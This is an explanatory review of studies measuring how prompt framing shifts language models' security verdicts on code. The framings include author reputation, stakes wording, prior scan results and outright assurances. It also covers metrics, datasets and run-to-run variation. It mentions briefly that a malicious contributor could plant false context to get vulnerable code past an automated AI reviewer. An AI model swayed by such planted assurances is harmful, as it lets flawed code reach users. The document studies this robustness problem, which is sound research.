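# Sensitivity of language-model vulnerability judgments to prompt framing

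## How a model's verdict on code is obtained and how its stability is measured

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read source code and report whether it contains a security flaw. Programmers use them to review changes before release, and security teams to audit whole programs. The model's answer, vulnerable or safe, is its verdict. The code usually comes with a written request, which may name the author, describe what is at stake, suggest a kind of bug or include the result of an earlier scan. These details often change the verdict even when the code is the same.

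Framing means anything in the prompt, other than the code and the output format, that may push the verdict toward one answer. Changing the framing can make a model more likely to answer "vulnerable" for all code, whether or not it is flawed. It can also make the model better at telling flawed code from sound code. Both effects can raise the number of real flaws the model catches, so they are easy to confuse.

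Take a short C function that copies text from a caller into a 32-byte field:

```c
void set_label(struct item *it, const char *src, size_t len) {
    memcpy(it->label, src, len);
    it->label[len] = '\0';
}
```

Nothing compares `len` with the size of the field. A caller who passes 500 bytes overwrites whatever lies next in memory, and attackers can sometimes use that to take over a program. One added line fixes it:

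```c
void set_label(struct item *it, const char *src, size_t len) {
    if (len >= sizeof(it->label)) return;
    memcpy(it->label, src, len);
    it->label[len] = '\0';
}
```

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) got different verdicts from eight models on identical code by changing the prompt's description of its author. One prompt attributed the code to the team's principal security engineer, formerly of Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, and another to a junior developer fresh out of university. Both asked whether the code was safe or vulnerable. The neutral prompt, used as a baseline, gave no hint about the author, the stakes or the expected answer: "Review the following code to identify whether it is safe or vulnerable." Other prompts contained an assurance, which is a claim that the code is safe, or an alarm, which is a claim that it is unsafe.

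If the bug in `set_label` appeared in a published product, it could receive an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalog of known vulnerabilities, which gained more than 40,000 entries in 2024. A companion scheme, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), sorts flaws by kind. For example, writing past the end of a buffer is CWE-787, and SQL injection, where user input becomes part of a database command, is CWE-89. The two versions of `set_label` form a patched pair. Pairs are useful in tests because their text is nearly identical, so a model can't get both versions right by recognizing the project or the programming style.

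Researchers ask models for verdicts on code in several ways. Of the 227 studies that Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, 156 ask for a yes or no, 90 ask which class of flaw the code contains, and 27 ask about one named class. Some studies do more than one of these.

The amount of code in the prompt matters too. According to *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024), nine in ten recent papers on machine-learning detectors define the task as judging a single function. A single function fits easily into a prompt, but the prompt then leaves out the code that calls it. If every caller of `set_label` already limits `len` to 31, no attacker can reach the overflow.

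Showing the model a whole file gives it more context, but also more code it could flag. In the files used in *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026), the median length was 707 lines and the median patch changed 5 lines. A verdict of "vulnerable" without further detail could easily refer to something other than the known flaw.

For a whole repository, the model usually works as an agent, reading files and running tools over many steps inside software called a harness. It then writes a report, and someone has to decide what counts as a hit. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) audited four WordPress plugins this way, the largest with about 350,000 lines of PHP. Two of the researchers searched every report, one of which listed 48 findings, for the one flaw they already knew about. They counted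 a detection only if the class, the endpoint and the parameter matched the public proof of concept.

A model's yes-or-no verdict has to be extracted from its written answer. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, required a fixed verdict line at the top of each answer, ran every function three times and took the majority. They then had three other models extract the verdicts from the full answers instead. Across 68 models the median change in score was 0.001, though for individual models it reached 0.17. When output was limited to 1,024 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), GPT-5.2 produced no verdict line for 19.3% of samples. If a study counted those samples as "safe" without saying so, its results would partly reflect the length limit rather than the model's judgment.

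### Willingness to flag and discrimination

Recall is the share of vulnerable samples that the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of safe samples that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged samples that are vulnerable. A verdict flip is a change in the model's verdict when the code is identical or differs only by a behavior-preserving edit, such as a renamed variable.

A model's verdicts can be described as if it gave each function a suspicion score and answered "vulnerable" whenever the score passed a threshold. This is a simplification, and the model need not actually store such a number. Willingness to flag is how low the threshold is. Lowering it makes the model catch more real flaws but also raise more false alarms. Discrimination is how far the scores of vulnerable functions sit above those of safe ones, which moving the threshold does not change.

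Suppose a model judges 100 vulnerable functions and their 100 patched versions under two prompts, A and B. Prompt C is there for contrast.

| Prompt | Vulnerable functions flagged | Patched functions flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 | 85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| B | 60 | 55 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| C | 90 | 55 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

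Prompts A and B both produce correct verdicts 52.5% of the time. A's recall is 30 points higher, but it also flags 30 more patched functions, so comparing recall alone would be misleading. The two prompts differ in threshold but hardly at all in discrimination. Prompt C illustrates a real improvement, with the same recall as A and 30 fewer false alarms. Shahriar and colleagues found that actual changes of framing are much more like the step from B to A, with recall and false positives rising or falling almost together.

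F1, a popular summary score defined as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, hides the difference. It is 0.65 for prompt A and 0.56 for prompt B, so A appears clearly better. Cichoń and Dmitruk found the same pattern in real results. Over 42 combinations of model and benchmark, F1 correlated strongly with how often a model flagged both halves of a pair (a rank correlation of 0.86) but only weakly with how often it got both halves right (0.16).

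Precision is also near one half partly because half the test samples are vulnerable. Most real code is safe. With 33 safe functions for every vulnerable one, and the same flagging rates as in the table, precision would fall to about 3% under both A and B. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) criticize accuracy for a related reason, which is that a detector that never flags anything scores very well on a realistic mix.

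Their remedy is to score each patched pair as a unit. The model can get both halves right, flag both, clear both, or get both wrong by reversing the verdicts. Cichoń and Dmitruk add a baseline for interpreting those four counts. A detector that flags every function with the same probability *p*, whatever the code, gets a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reverses it with the same probability, so the expected difference between correct and reversed pairs is zero for any *p*. At *p* = 0.9, it would on average flag both halves of 81% of pairs and get 9% right by chance.

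The share of pairs judged correctly minus the share reversed was indistinguishable from zero for 37 of the 68 models tested, all of them open models with at most 36 billion parameters. The seven models accessed through commercial interfaces beat the baseline by a small margin on a set of 1,000 pairs. Grok 4.3 did best, with 25.4% of pairs correct and 3.7% reversed. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven and flagged both halves of 81.9% of pairs.

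### Run-to-run variation

Models can also change their verdict even when the prompt stays the same. A model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes how the model then picks one in a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely token. At temperature 0, the model should always pick that token.

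In practice, a model's answers can still vary at temperature 0. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) points to hardware effects, such as the way graphics processors run calculations in parallel, and notes that users of GPT-5 cannot set the temperature at all. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which studied models as evaluators but not security review, found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed answers from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

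Agents' results are less stable because agents make many decisions in a row. *Agentic Security* (2026) reports that two customers of a scanning tool re-ran the same scan on unchanged code and got different numbers of findings. By the paper's bound, two runs of *L* decisions match throughout with probability at most κ to the power *L* if no single decision recurs with probability above κ. With κ at 0.99 and 200 decisions, the bound is about 13%. Two runs can reach the same finding through different decisions, so their reports will usually agree more than their decisions do.

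Neef and colleagues ran each audit three times with identical prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 found the known flaw in 55%, 70% and 65% of cases in the three runs. Gemini 3.1 gave the same outcome all three times for 95% of the combinations of prompt and plugin, Claude for 75%, and two Qwen models for only 50%. One of those Qwen models, Qwen 3.5, had a detection rate of 35% in every run, but its outcomes varied for half of the combinations, so a stable detection rate does not show that individual verdicts are stable.

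The framing effect is the rate of flips beyond what occurs when the same prompt runs twice. If 8 verdicts in 100 change between two runs of the neutral prompt, and 11 change when an author's name is added, the name accounts for roughly 3 of the 11.

Shahriar and colleagues tested whether noise could explain their results. They repeated the experiments three times on 360 functions, with every model except Gemini. The recall gaps between opposite framings had a mean standard deviation of 3.33 points across runs, and in 37 of 42 cases the gap was too large for that variation to explain. They also re-ran everything at temperature 0, where the average gap was 18.5 points, compared with 19.7 at their usual setting of 0.2.

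The third check was McNemar's test, which uses only the samples whose verdict changed. If framing had no effect, flips toward "vulnerable" and "safe" should be about equally common. A split of 20 to 5 would be unlikely to arise by chance, while 13 to 12 would be unsurprising. Of the 144 gaps, 133 were significant by this test.

The test measures only the net change in verdicts, so it can miss changes that offset each other. When the attribution switched from the senior to the junior author, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict on 12 vulnerable functions from safe to vulnerable and on 15 from vulnerable to safe. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposite effects of the author's reputation that cancel out. They may be right, but ordinary run-to-run variation would produce the same pattern, and in the repeated runs Claude's gap was not distinguishable from zero.

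### Where the test code comes from

Three public datasets supply much of the code in these experiments.

| Dataset | Unit | Size | Languages | CWE classes | Share of "vulnerable" labels judged correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PrimeVul | Function | 235,768 functions, including 5,480 patched pairs | C and C++ | 140 | 86–92% |
| CVEfixes | Function, file or commit | 277,948 functions | 27 | 272 | 51.7% |
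| CrossVul | File | 27,476 files, in 13,738 patched pairs | More than 40 | 168 | 47.8% |

Kaniewski and colleagues report the sizes of CVEfixes and CrossVul. The last column comes from Ding and colleagues, who built PrimeVul, and is based on small hand-checked samples.

All three take their labels from fixing commits, which are code changes that repaired a known flaw. The usual rule is that whatever the commit changed was vulnerable before and safe afterwards. But programmers often tidy up in the same commit, which may also change callers, tests and unrelated code. PrimeVul uses a stricter rule, labeling a function vulnerable only if the commit changed no other function or the official CVE description points to it. Even this rule can fail. *Beyond the Diff* (2026) observes that a commit that changes a single function can be a partial fix, and that untouched functions may contain undiscovered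 flaws.

In the largest check of these labels so far, *VulValidate*, Zhang and Chen (2026) had agents rebuild the old and repaired versions of each program and try to trigger the flaw by running them. Of 35,849 "vulnerable" labels in PrimeVul and two similar collections, they confirmed 57.2% and corrected 19.0%. Another 22.3% stayed undecided, and those functions could still be vulnerable because the agents may have missed the input that triggers the flaw.

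Wrong labels distort some measures more than others. Suppose half of the functions labeled "vulnerable" are actually safe, and the model flags them as often as other safe code. The measured gap between recall and false positive rate is then half its true size. Poor discrimination on CrossVul or CVEfixes may therefore be partly due to wrong labels, but this is a less likely explanation on PrimeVul. Wrong labels don't affect the count of verdict flips, which requires only two verdicts on the same code, though a label is still needed to tell whether a flip improved the verdict.

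Missing context is harder to fix. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* found that functions labeled "vulnerable" are often vulnerable only because of how other code calls them, and many labeled "safe" would be vulnerable if different code called them. *Mono* (2025) describes "undecidable" patches, where the code shown contains no visible sign of the flaw. In one, an ordinary assignment broke an unwritten rule that certain accounts should not have fake email addresses.

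Cichoń and Dmitruk have evidence that a lack of information in the function itself doesn't fully explain why models do badly on pairs. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six open models, and it ranked the vulnerable half of a pair above its patched half about 81% of the time. The models' written verdicts scored 50% to 57%, so the function text contains usable information that the verdicts don't reflect. The classifier seems to pick up on code that patches typically add, such as an extra check, so its results may not show an understanding of the flaw.

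A patch fixes one bug but leaves any others in the file. Alexopoulos and colleagues examined 240 alerts that models had raised on patched CrossVul files under a neutral prompt. About a quarter identified real bugs unrelated to the CVE in question, and for Claude Opus 4.5 the share was 57.5%. False positive rates measured on patched files are therefore upper bounds, and they probably make weak models look better relative to strong ones than they are.

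Published studies often don't examine the wording of their prompts. *Chasing Shadows*, a survey by Evertz, Risse and colleagues presented at the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), covers 72 papers on LLMs and security from eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers independently read each paper and checked it for nine pitfalls. One of these is prompt sensitivity, which the survey defines as using one fixed prompt for all models and experiments, or a prompt with too little detail for the task.

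The reviewers found this pitfall in 23 of the 72 papers (31.9%). It was present throughout 13, affected part of the method in 5, and was likely but unproven in the other 5. Five of the 23 papers discussed it. Only 15 of the 72 papers were about vulnerability detection, so the figure describes LLM security research in general. It also counts papers that failed to guard against the problem, and some of their results might well hold if the prompt were reworded. Evertz and colleagues advise researchers to vary the prompt and report how much the results change.

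## Experiments that change only the context around the code

The most direct test of framing keeps the code fixed, changes a sentence of the prompt and compares the verdicts. Shahriar and colleagues ran this test on five open models (Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 Coder and Mistral Small 3) and three commercial ones (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They used 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and their patched versions from the PrimeVul test set, along with 1,242 Java and 970 Python samples from the CleanVul dataset. The CleanVul samples are all vulnerable, so for Java and Python the experiment could measure recall but not false positives.

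These experiments varied what the prompt said about who wrote the code, the task or its stakes, and what an earlier scan had found. Each factor had two wordings, in case a result depended on one particular phrase, and each wording had a reassuring and an alarming version.

| What varies | Reassuring version | Alarming version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Author, security background | Principal security engineer, formerly of Project Zero | "newly hired junior developer" |
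| Author, general record | "a long-time contributor with thousands of merged patches" | "a first-time contributor with no merged patches" |
| Stakes | Recognizing safe code "keeps the development pipeline running smoothly" | Missing a flaw "can result in a security breach" |
| Task | Check that the code complies with guidelines for secure coding | Look for possible violations of those guidelines |
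| Earlier scan, explicit | An automated analysis marked the code "SAFE" | It marked the code "VULNERABLE" |
| Earlier scan, implicit | The code "passed" the pre-merge security checks | It "did not pass" |

The two stakes prompts differ only in the sentence about consequences. The two task prompts differ more. One asks the model to verify compliance and the other asks it to look for violations, which the paper acknowledges are different jobs. A fixed system instruction told the model to act as a security reviewer throughout.

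### How far the verdicts moved

The recall gap is recall under the alarming version minus recall under the reassuring one, so a positive gap means the model caught more flaws when the context was alarming. The gaps for C and C++ are below, in percentage points. An asterisk marks gaps that were not significant by McNemar's test.

| Model | Neutral recall (%) | Author, security | Author, general | Stakes | Task | Scan, explicit | Scan, implicit |
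| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 | 91.3 | +12.6 | +20.9 | +36.3 | +15.0 | +9.2 | +9.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 52.2 | +17.6 | +45.9 | +35.0 | +29.7 | +40.9 | +20.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 32.6 | +16.9 | +17.5 | +19.8 | +22.0 | +25.4 | +16.6 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 39.3 | +21.6 | +11.2 | +25.5 | +30.4 | +27.7 | +9.7 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 81.6 | +23.5 | +25.5 | +29.7 | +26.0 | −9.4 | +21.6 |
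| GPT-5.2 | 90.1 | −4.4 | +1.1* | +21.5 | +11.5 | −9.3 | −0.5* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1 | −0.7* | −0.4* | +13.6 | +16.9 | +28.1 | +10.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.7 | +3.8 | +0.0* | +19.9 | +5.6 | +4.3 | +7.8 |

Every stakes and task gap was positive and significant in all eight models and all three languages. Of the 144 gaps, 11 were not significant. Nine of these concerned the author, and the other two were GPT-5.2's response to the pre-merge checks.

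To compare models with different starting points, Shahriar and colleagues divided the absolute size of each gap by the model's neutral recall. The average was 33.2% for stakes and task, 23.5% for the earlier scan and 18.4% for the author. These relative figures give a lot of weight to models with low neutral recall. For example, DeepSeek's 17.5-point gap for the author's general record is 53% of its neutral recall, while Llama 4's larger gap of 20.9 points is 23% of its neutral recall.

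By the same measure, the open models were about six times as susceptible as the commercial ones to the author, 2.4 times as susceptible to the scan, and 1.7 times as susceptible to stakes and task.

### Lowering recall and raising it

Comparison with the neutral prompt shows how much of the gap comes from the reassuring version lowering recall and how much from the alarming version raising it. When the prompts described different stakes, nearly all of the gap came from the reassuring version. Praising smooth pipelines lowered recall in C and C++ by an average of 25.4 points from neutral, while warning of a breach changed it by only 0.2 points. With the task wording, most of the gap came from the alarming version. Asking the model to verify compliance lowered recall by 3.5 points, and asking it to identify violations raised it by 16.1.

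Shahriar and colleagues suggest that a warning about breaches adds little to what models already associate with security review, whereas avoiding delays is a new reason to answer "safe". This explanation seems plausible, but they did not test it. Individual models also varied widely around the average for violations. Qwen3 Coder gained 36 points and GPT-5.2 only 4, probably because GPT-5.2 already flagged 90% of the vulnerable functions.

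Describing the author as a principal engineer with a security background lowered recall by 7 to 18 points in both Llama models, DeepSeek and Mistral, while describing them as a junior developer without one raised it by only 3 to 6. Descriptions of the author's general record had the largest effect on Llama 3.3, whose recall rose from 52% to 85% when the author was a first-time contributor. The paper treats this wording as unrelated to security and concludes that any statement about the author can sway most of the open models. That may go too far, because the prompt also says the contributor's earlier work was rejected for inefficiency and "memory bottlenecks", and a reference to memory problems in C may be relevant to security.

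Mentioning the code's author can also change recall. Claude's recall was about 10 points higher than with the neutral prompt when the prompt mentioned either the principal engineer or the junior developer, so comparing only those two prompts would miss this large change. Qwen3 Coder's recall was 24 points higher when the prompt praised a long-time contributor than when it mentioned no author.

Studies of academic peer review by language models have reached different conclusions about whether the author's reputation affects the review. In *Prestige over merit* (2025), an experiment on more than 1,000 economics papers, models gave higher ratings to top male authors and elite institutions. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), prestige did not affect two models' scores or their detection of errors. A null result in two models is not surprising, since the author also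 had little effect on some of the models that reviewed code.

The strength of the scan result's wording mattered mainly when the result was reassuring. In five of the six models that responded in the expected direction, replacing "SAFE" with "passed" shrank the average distance from neutral recall from 11.1 points to 4.1. When the result was alarming, the distance stayed at 8.0. The two wordings also describe different kinds of check, so the strength of the claim may not fully explain the difference.

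Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, found that earlier results had much less effect when models rated code review answers. Adding a low earlier score and a note that the text was a revision lowered those ratings by 0.05 on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers. They used only five code review texts, and a small change in a rating is hard to compare with a change in a yes-or-no verdict.

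### Recall and false positives move together

Shahriar and colleagues compared the recall gap with the gap in the false positive rate for each of the 48 combinations of model and wording in C and C++. A straight line fitted to the 48 points had a slope of 0.994, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.916 to 1.073, and the correlation was 0.965. On average, each extra point of recall came with about one extra point in the false positive rate. At temperature 0, the slope was 1.059.

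Llama 3.3 had some of the largest changes.

| Prompt | Recall | False positive rate | Difference | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smooth pipelines | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.7 | 61% |
| Scan marked "SAFE" | 28.3% | 23.0% | 5.3 | 55% |
| Neutral | 52.2% | 49.4% | 2.8 | 51% |
| Scan marked "VULNERABLE" | 69.2% | 67.6% | 1.6 | 51% |
| First-time contributor | 85.3% | 79.9% | 5.4 | 52% |

Recall ranges from 11% to 85%, while precision stays close to one half in most rows. The reason is arithmetic. With equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, recall *R* and false positive rate *F*, precision is *R*/(*R* + *F*), which can be rewritten as

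1/2 + (*R* − *F*) / (2(*R* + *F*)).

If *R* and *F* rise by the same amount, *R* − *F* stays the same. For Llama 3.3 that difference is only a few points, so the second term is small unless the model flags very little. In the first row, the model flagged 46 vulnerable functions and 30 patched ones, and its precision is higher, at 61%, mostly because a similar difference is divided by a much smaller total. Llama 3.3 now missed nearly nine flaws in ten, so the higher precision doesn't show that praising smooth pipelines made it a better detector.

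Shahriar and colleagues also checked whether any framing raised recall more than false positives, compared with the neutral framing. This happened in 14 of the 48 combinations, all with open models. The largest net gain was 3.6 points, about the size of the run-to-run variation in the recall gaps.

These results are good evidence that framing changes how readily models flag code as vulnerable, but one reason for caution about the near-perfect slope is that most of the models could barely tell vulnerable functions from patched ones to begin with. Llama 4 flagged 91% of both under the neutral prompt. Ding and colleagues found the same problem with PrimeVul in 2024, when GPT-4 could not tell most of its pairs apart.

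Claude and Gemini did discriminate somewhat under the neutral prompt, where their recall exceeded their false positive rate by 10 and 12 points, respectively. When the prompt asked for violations, the gap fell to less than 1 point for Claude and 2.5 for Gemini, because both models then flagged more than 90% of the samples. A large enough change in a model's tendency to flag can thus make its verdicts useless for sorting code, even if its underlying ability is the same.

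The other reason is the use of patched pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk found that 64 of 68 models gave both halves of a pair the same answer more often than they would if they judged each half independently. The halves share almost all their text, so a framing sentence that flips one verdict will often flip the other. Framing might raise false positives less on ordinary safe code. The PrimeVul results show that framing doesn't help a model tell a flaw from its fix, but it might still help a model tell flawed code from other sound code.

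Some evidence from outside security suggests that the pattern doesn't depend entirely on such pairs. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) asked models whether solutions to programming problems were correct, using correct and incorrect submissions that were not edited versions of each other. Comments such as "I'm new to coding" lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate by 5.1 percentage points for correct Python solutions and 7.9 points for incorrect ones. Claims of expertise generally had less effect. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) had models choose the better of two pieces of code. Several kinds of cue, such as appeals to authority, raised accuracy when they favored the right option and lowered it when they favored the wrong one.

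Liu and Gao (2026) argue in *Trusting the Tool* that a change in willingness to flag code does not by itself explain their data, in which false assurances from an analysis tool moved verdicts more than false alarms did.

### New verdicts for the wrong reason

Higher recall can also overstate how many flaws a model has found. GPT-5.2 labeled nine vulnerable functions "safe" under both the neutral prompt and the junior-developer prompt, but "vulnerable" when the prompt attributed the code to the principal security engineer. Shahriar and colleagues compared its explanations with the real flaws and found that two were right, two were partly right and five were clearly wrong.

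In one of the five, a model file with duplicate attribute names makes an internal check fail and crashes the program. GPT-5.2 called the logic safe under the neutral prompt. When the prompt presented the security engineer as the author, it reported a "potential dangling pointer" (a reference to memory that is no longer valid), which the code did not contain. The benchmark still counts this verdict as a correct detection, though a programmer who followed the report would look for the wrong bug.

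Nine functions from one model are a small sample, and ten words leave little room to describe a flaw. The count does show that most of this gain in recall didn't reflect better understanding, but it doesn't show that framing makes explanations worse. The paper gives no comparable figure for functions that GPT-5.2 flagged under the neutral prompt, and these nine may have been hard.

### Models that respond in reverse

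GPT-5.2 caught more flaws when the prompt attributed the code to a principal security engineer (94.0%) than under the neutral prompt (90.1%) or with a junior developer as the author (89.6%). It flagged 23 vulnerable functions only with the engineer as the author and 5 only with the junior developer, the opposite of the expected pattern. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the engineer's credentials lead the model to analyze the code more carefully. But the false positive rate also rose, from 86.0% under the neutral prompt to 90.3% with the engineer, so the credentials seem to have made GPT-5.2 more likely to flag code in general rather than more careful.

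This reversal is also fragile. It appeared in Java and Python as well, but it was indistinguishable from zero in the repeated C and C++ runs, and its direction changed at temperature 0. GPT-5.2's reaction to an explicit scan verdict is more convincing. "VULNERABLE" lowered its recall 9.0 points below neutral, while "SAFE" made almost no difference, and the gap between the two verdicts was 8 to 10 points in all three languages.

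In C and C++, Claude's judgments changed in both directions, and the changes nearly canceled out. It caught more flaws when the prompt described the code's author as the principal engineer, by 9.7 points in Java and 5.5 in Python.

Mistral's recall moved in the opposite direction to the scan result only when the result was explicit. It rose by 3.4 points with "SAFE" and fell by 6.0 with "VULNERABLE", but fell by 9.4 with "passed" and rose by 12.2 with "did not pass". The same switch occurred in Java and Python, so it is unlikely to be noise. The paper does not explain these reversals. A simple correction, such as always discounting an alarm after a failed scan, would not work because the right adjustment would depend on the model and even on the phrase.

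### Flaws that require reasoning

Two of the researchers independently sorted the 14 most common CWE classes in the C and C++ data into two groups, and they agreed on 13. The first group contains flaws that can only be found by reasoning about how the program behaves. Division by zero is one, because the reviewer has to work out which values can reach the division. The second group contains flaws with a recognizable surface pattern, such as freeing the same memory twice. The missing length check in `set_label` would belong in the second group.

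| What varies | Average gap, flaws that need reasoning | Average gap, pattern-like flaws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Author | 17.0 | 8.6 |
| Earlier scan | 16.8 | 10.5 |
| Task | 23.2 | 18.0 |
| Stakes | 25.7 | 24.8 |

Shahriar and colleagues think that verdicts on flaws that take reasoning to detect lie closer to the model's threshold. An unchecked copy into a fixed buffer looks suspicious enough that a small change in the threshold doesn't alter the verdict, but the same change can more easily alter the verdict on code that looks mostly correct. The stakes result fits this account, since praising smooth pipelines had a strong enough effect to lower recall in both groups, by 30 points in one and 27 in the other.

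A simpler explanation for the task-wording results is that the split may be between easy and hard flaws more than between two kinds of analysis. In a subset of four models, neutral recall was already 91% for pattern-like flaws, compared with 79% for the others. Asking for violations had less room to raise recall for pattern-like flaws, and it added 4 points for them and 11 for the others. Some classes are also small, with the cutoff at just over eight samples, so the ranking of individual classes is not very reliable.

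### Whether the context is legitimate information

One objection is that a reviewer should take some of this context into account. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014), a study of ten open-source projects, found that changes by less experienced contributors were 1.8 to 24 times more likely to be vulnerable. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) cites similar findings for the Apache web server. A failed scan is also evidence, although static analyzers, which examine code without running it, miss real bugs and raise many false alarms. People also respond to seniority. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that 447 Microsoft engineers rated identical code as slightly less secure when its label named a junior author.

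Shahriar and colleagues reply that the false positive rate rose almost as much as recall. They argue that it would not have risen if the context merely led models to inspect the code more closely, because the models would have found nothing wrong with safe code. They add that models cleared vulnerable functions they had previously flagged when a principal engineer's name was added to the prompt, though the name doesn't remove a flaw. They conclude that models use the context as a shortcut instead of analyzing the code.

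That is a good answer to the claim about closer inspection, but a less effective one to someone who says that background information should affect the verdict directly. Suppose a reviewer judges from the code alone that the chance of a flaw is 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. If the author's record doubles the odds to 4 to 3, the chance rises to 57%, and "vulnerable" becomes the more likely answer. A reviewer who did this for every function would flag more vulnerable functions and more safe ones. The joint rise in recall and false positives therefore isn't enough on its own to show that the model is irrational.

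The reversals are much harder to defend, because a scan that calls code vulnerable shouldn't make a model less likely to flag it. The stakes wording is also a problem for this defense, because it produced some of the largest gaps while providing no information about the code. The prompt asks a factual question, whether the code is safe or vulnerable. Even if the stakes wording tells the model which mistake is worse, and so where to set its threshold, a person who sees only the verdict can't tell that the threshold has moved.

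Even accurate context can lead a team to count the same information twice. This happens if the team already gives junior developers' code an extra review and the model's verdict also reflects the author's seniority. The context may also be false. Shahriar and colleagues show that a malicious contributor could exploit these effects to get vulnerable code past an automated reviewer.

### Isolated functions and one-shot answers

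The experiment gave the models single functions or short samples, without the surrounding code that *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* found necessary for judging more than 90% of functions in the most widely used datasets. When the code shown isn't enough to determine whether a function is vulnerable, a model may rely more on a remark about the author than it would if the callers were visible. The measured effects could therefore be larger than those in a review of a whole program.

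The models also had to answer in one step. The output instructions told them not to explain their thinking, and Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that the ten-word limit may have constrained their reasoning. A model that could trace a suspicious value through the program, or write a test before answering, might correct some of the flips. It might also use the extra steps to look for support for the answer the prompt suggested. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, and Shahriar and colleagues leave agents and repository-level review to future work.

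## Experiments that assert the code is safe or vulnerable

A prompt can state outright that the code is safe or that it contains a flaw. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested how such statements affect the judgments of six models, ranging from GPT-4o-mini to Claude Opus 4.5, on 247 vulnerable and 250 patched files. Each model judged every file under five prompts, for a total of 14,910 queries.

| Prompt | What it told the model |
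| --- | --- |
| Neutral | Review the code for potential security vulnerabilities |
| Weak alarm | The user thinks there might be a security issue |
| Strong alarm | The code has a vulnerability of a named class, and the model should find it |
| Weak assurance | The user believes the code is secure and asks the model to verify this |
| Strong assurance | A review found the code free of a named class of vulnerability, and the model should confirm this |

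The two strong prompts named the class recorded for the file's known flaw, so even the false assurance indicated what kind of bug to look for. All five prompts called for a yes or no first, then a line number, the code on that line and an explanation.

GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files under the neutral prompt and 3.6% (9 of 247) under the strong assurance. The detection rates of the three Claude models fell by 60, 22 and 7 percentage points.

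| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral | Vulnerable files flagged, strong assurance | Patched files cleared, neutral | Patched files cleared, strong assurance | Average accuracy, neutral | Average accuracy, strong assurance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 31.6% | 94.8% | 50.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 4.3% | 45.1% | 50.9% | 60.3% |
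| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 12.0% | 28.8% | 53.9% | 58.8% |

The last two columns average a model's accuracy on vulnerable files and its accuracy on patched ones. A model that guessed, or that gave every file the same verdict, would score 50%. All three Claude models score close to 50% under the neutral prompt. The other models can't score much higher, because every model except Haiku flagged at least 88% of the patched files. A model with that rate can average at most 56%, even if it flags every vulnerable file.

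When the prompt said only that the user believed the code was secure, Haiku cleared 87% of the patched files, up from 32%. The same statement lowered detection by only about 2 percentage points in Sonnet and Opus. Warnings that the code was vulnerable could not raise the flagging rate much, because most of the models already flagged nearly every file.

### Whether the assurance improved discrimination

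Sonnet's average rose by more than 9 points when the prompt called the code safe, because its false alarms fell by 41 points and its detections by only 22. The higher average does not necessarily mean that the assurance made Sonnet a better detector.

However, an average like this can rise when only the threshold changes and the suspicion scores stay the same. A model that flags nearly every file has a threshold below almost all of its scores. If those scores distinguish vulnerable files from patched ones at all, raising the threshold will at first clear patched files faster than vulnerable ones, which raises the average.

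Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates the two effects. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies it to models' refusals of unsafe requests, with these standard formulas:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ [z(recall) + z(false positive rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means the model better distinguishes vulnerable code from safe code, and a higher c means it is less likely to flag code as vulnerable.

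For Opus, the strong assurance changes the criterion (c) from −1.45 to −0.89 and discrimination (d′) from 0.54 to 0.66. If d′ had stayed at 0.54, the change in c alone would have raised the average from 53.9% to about 57%, which is most of Opus's gain.

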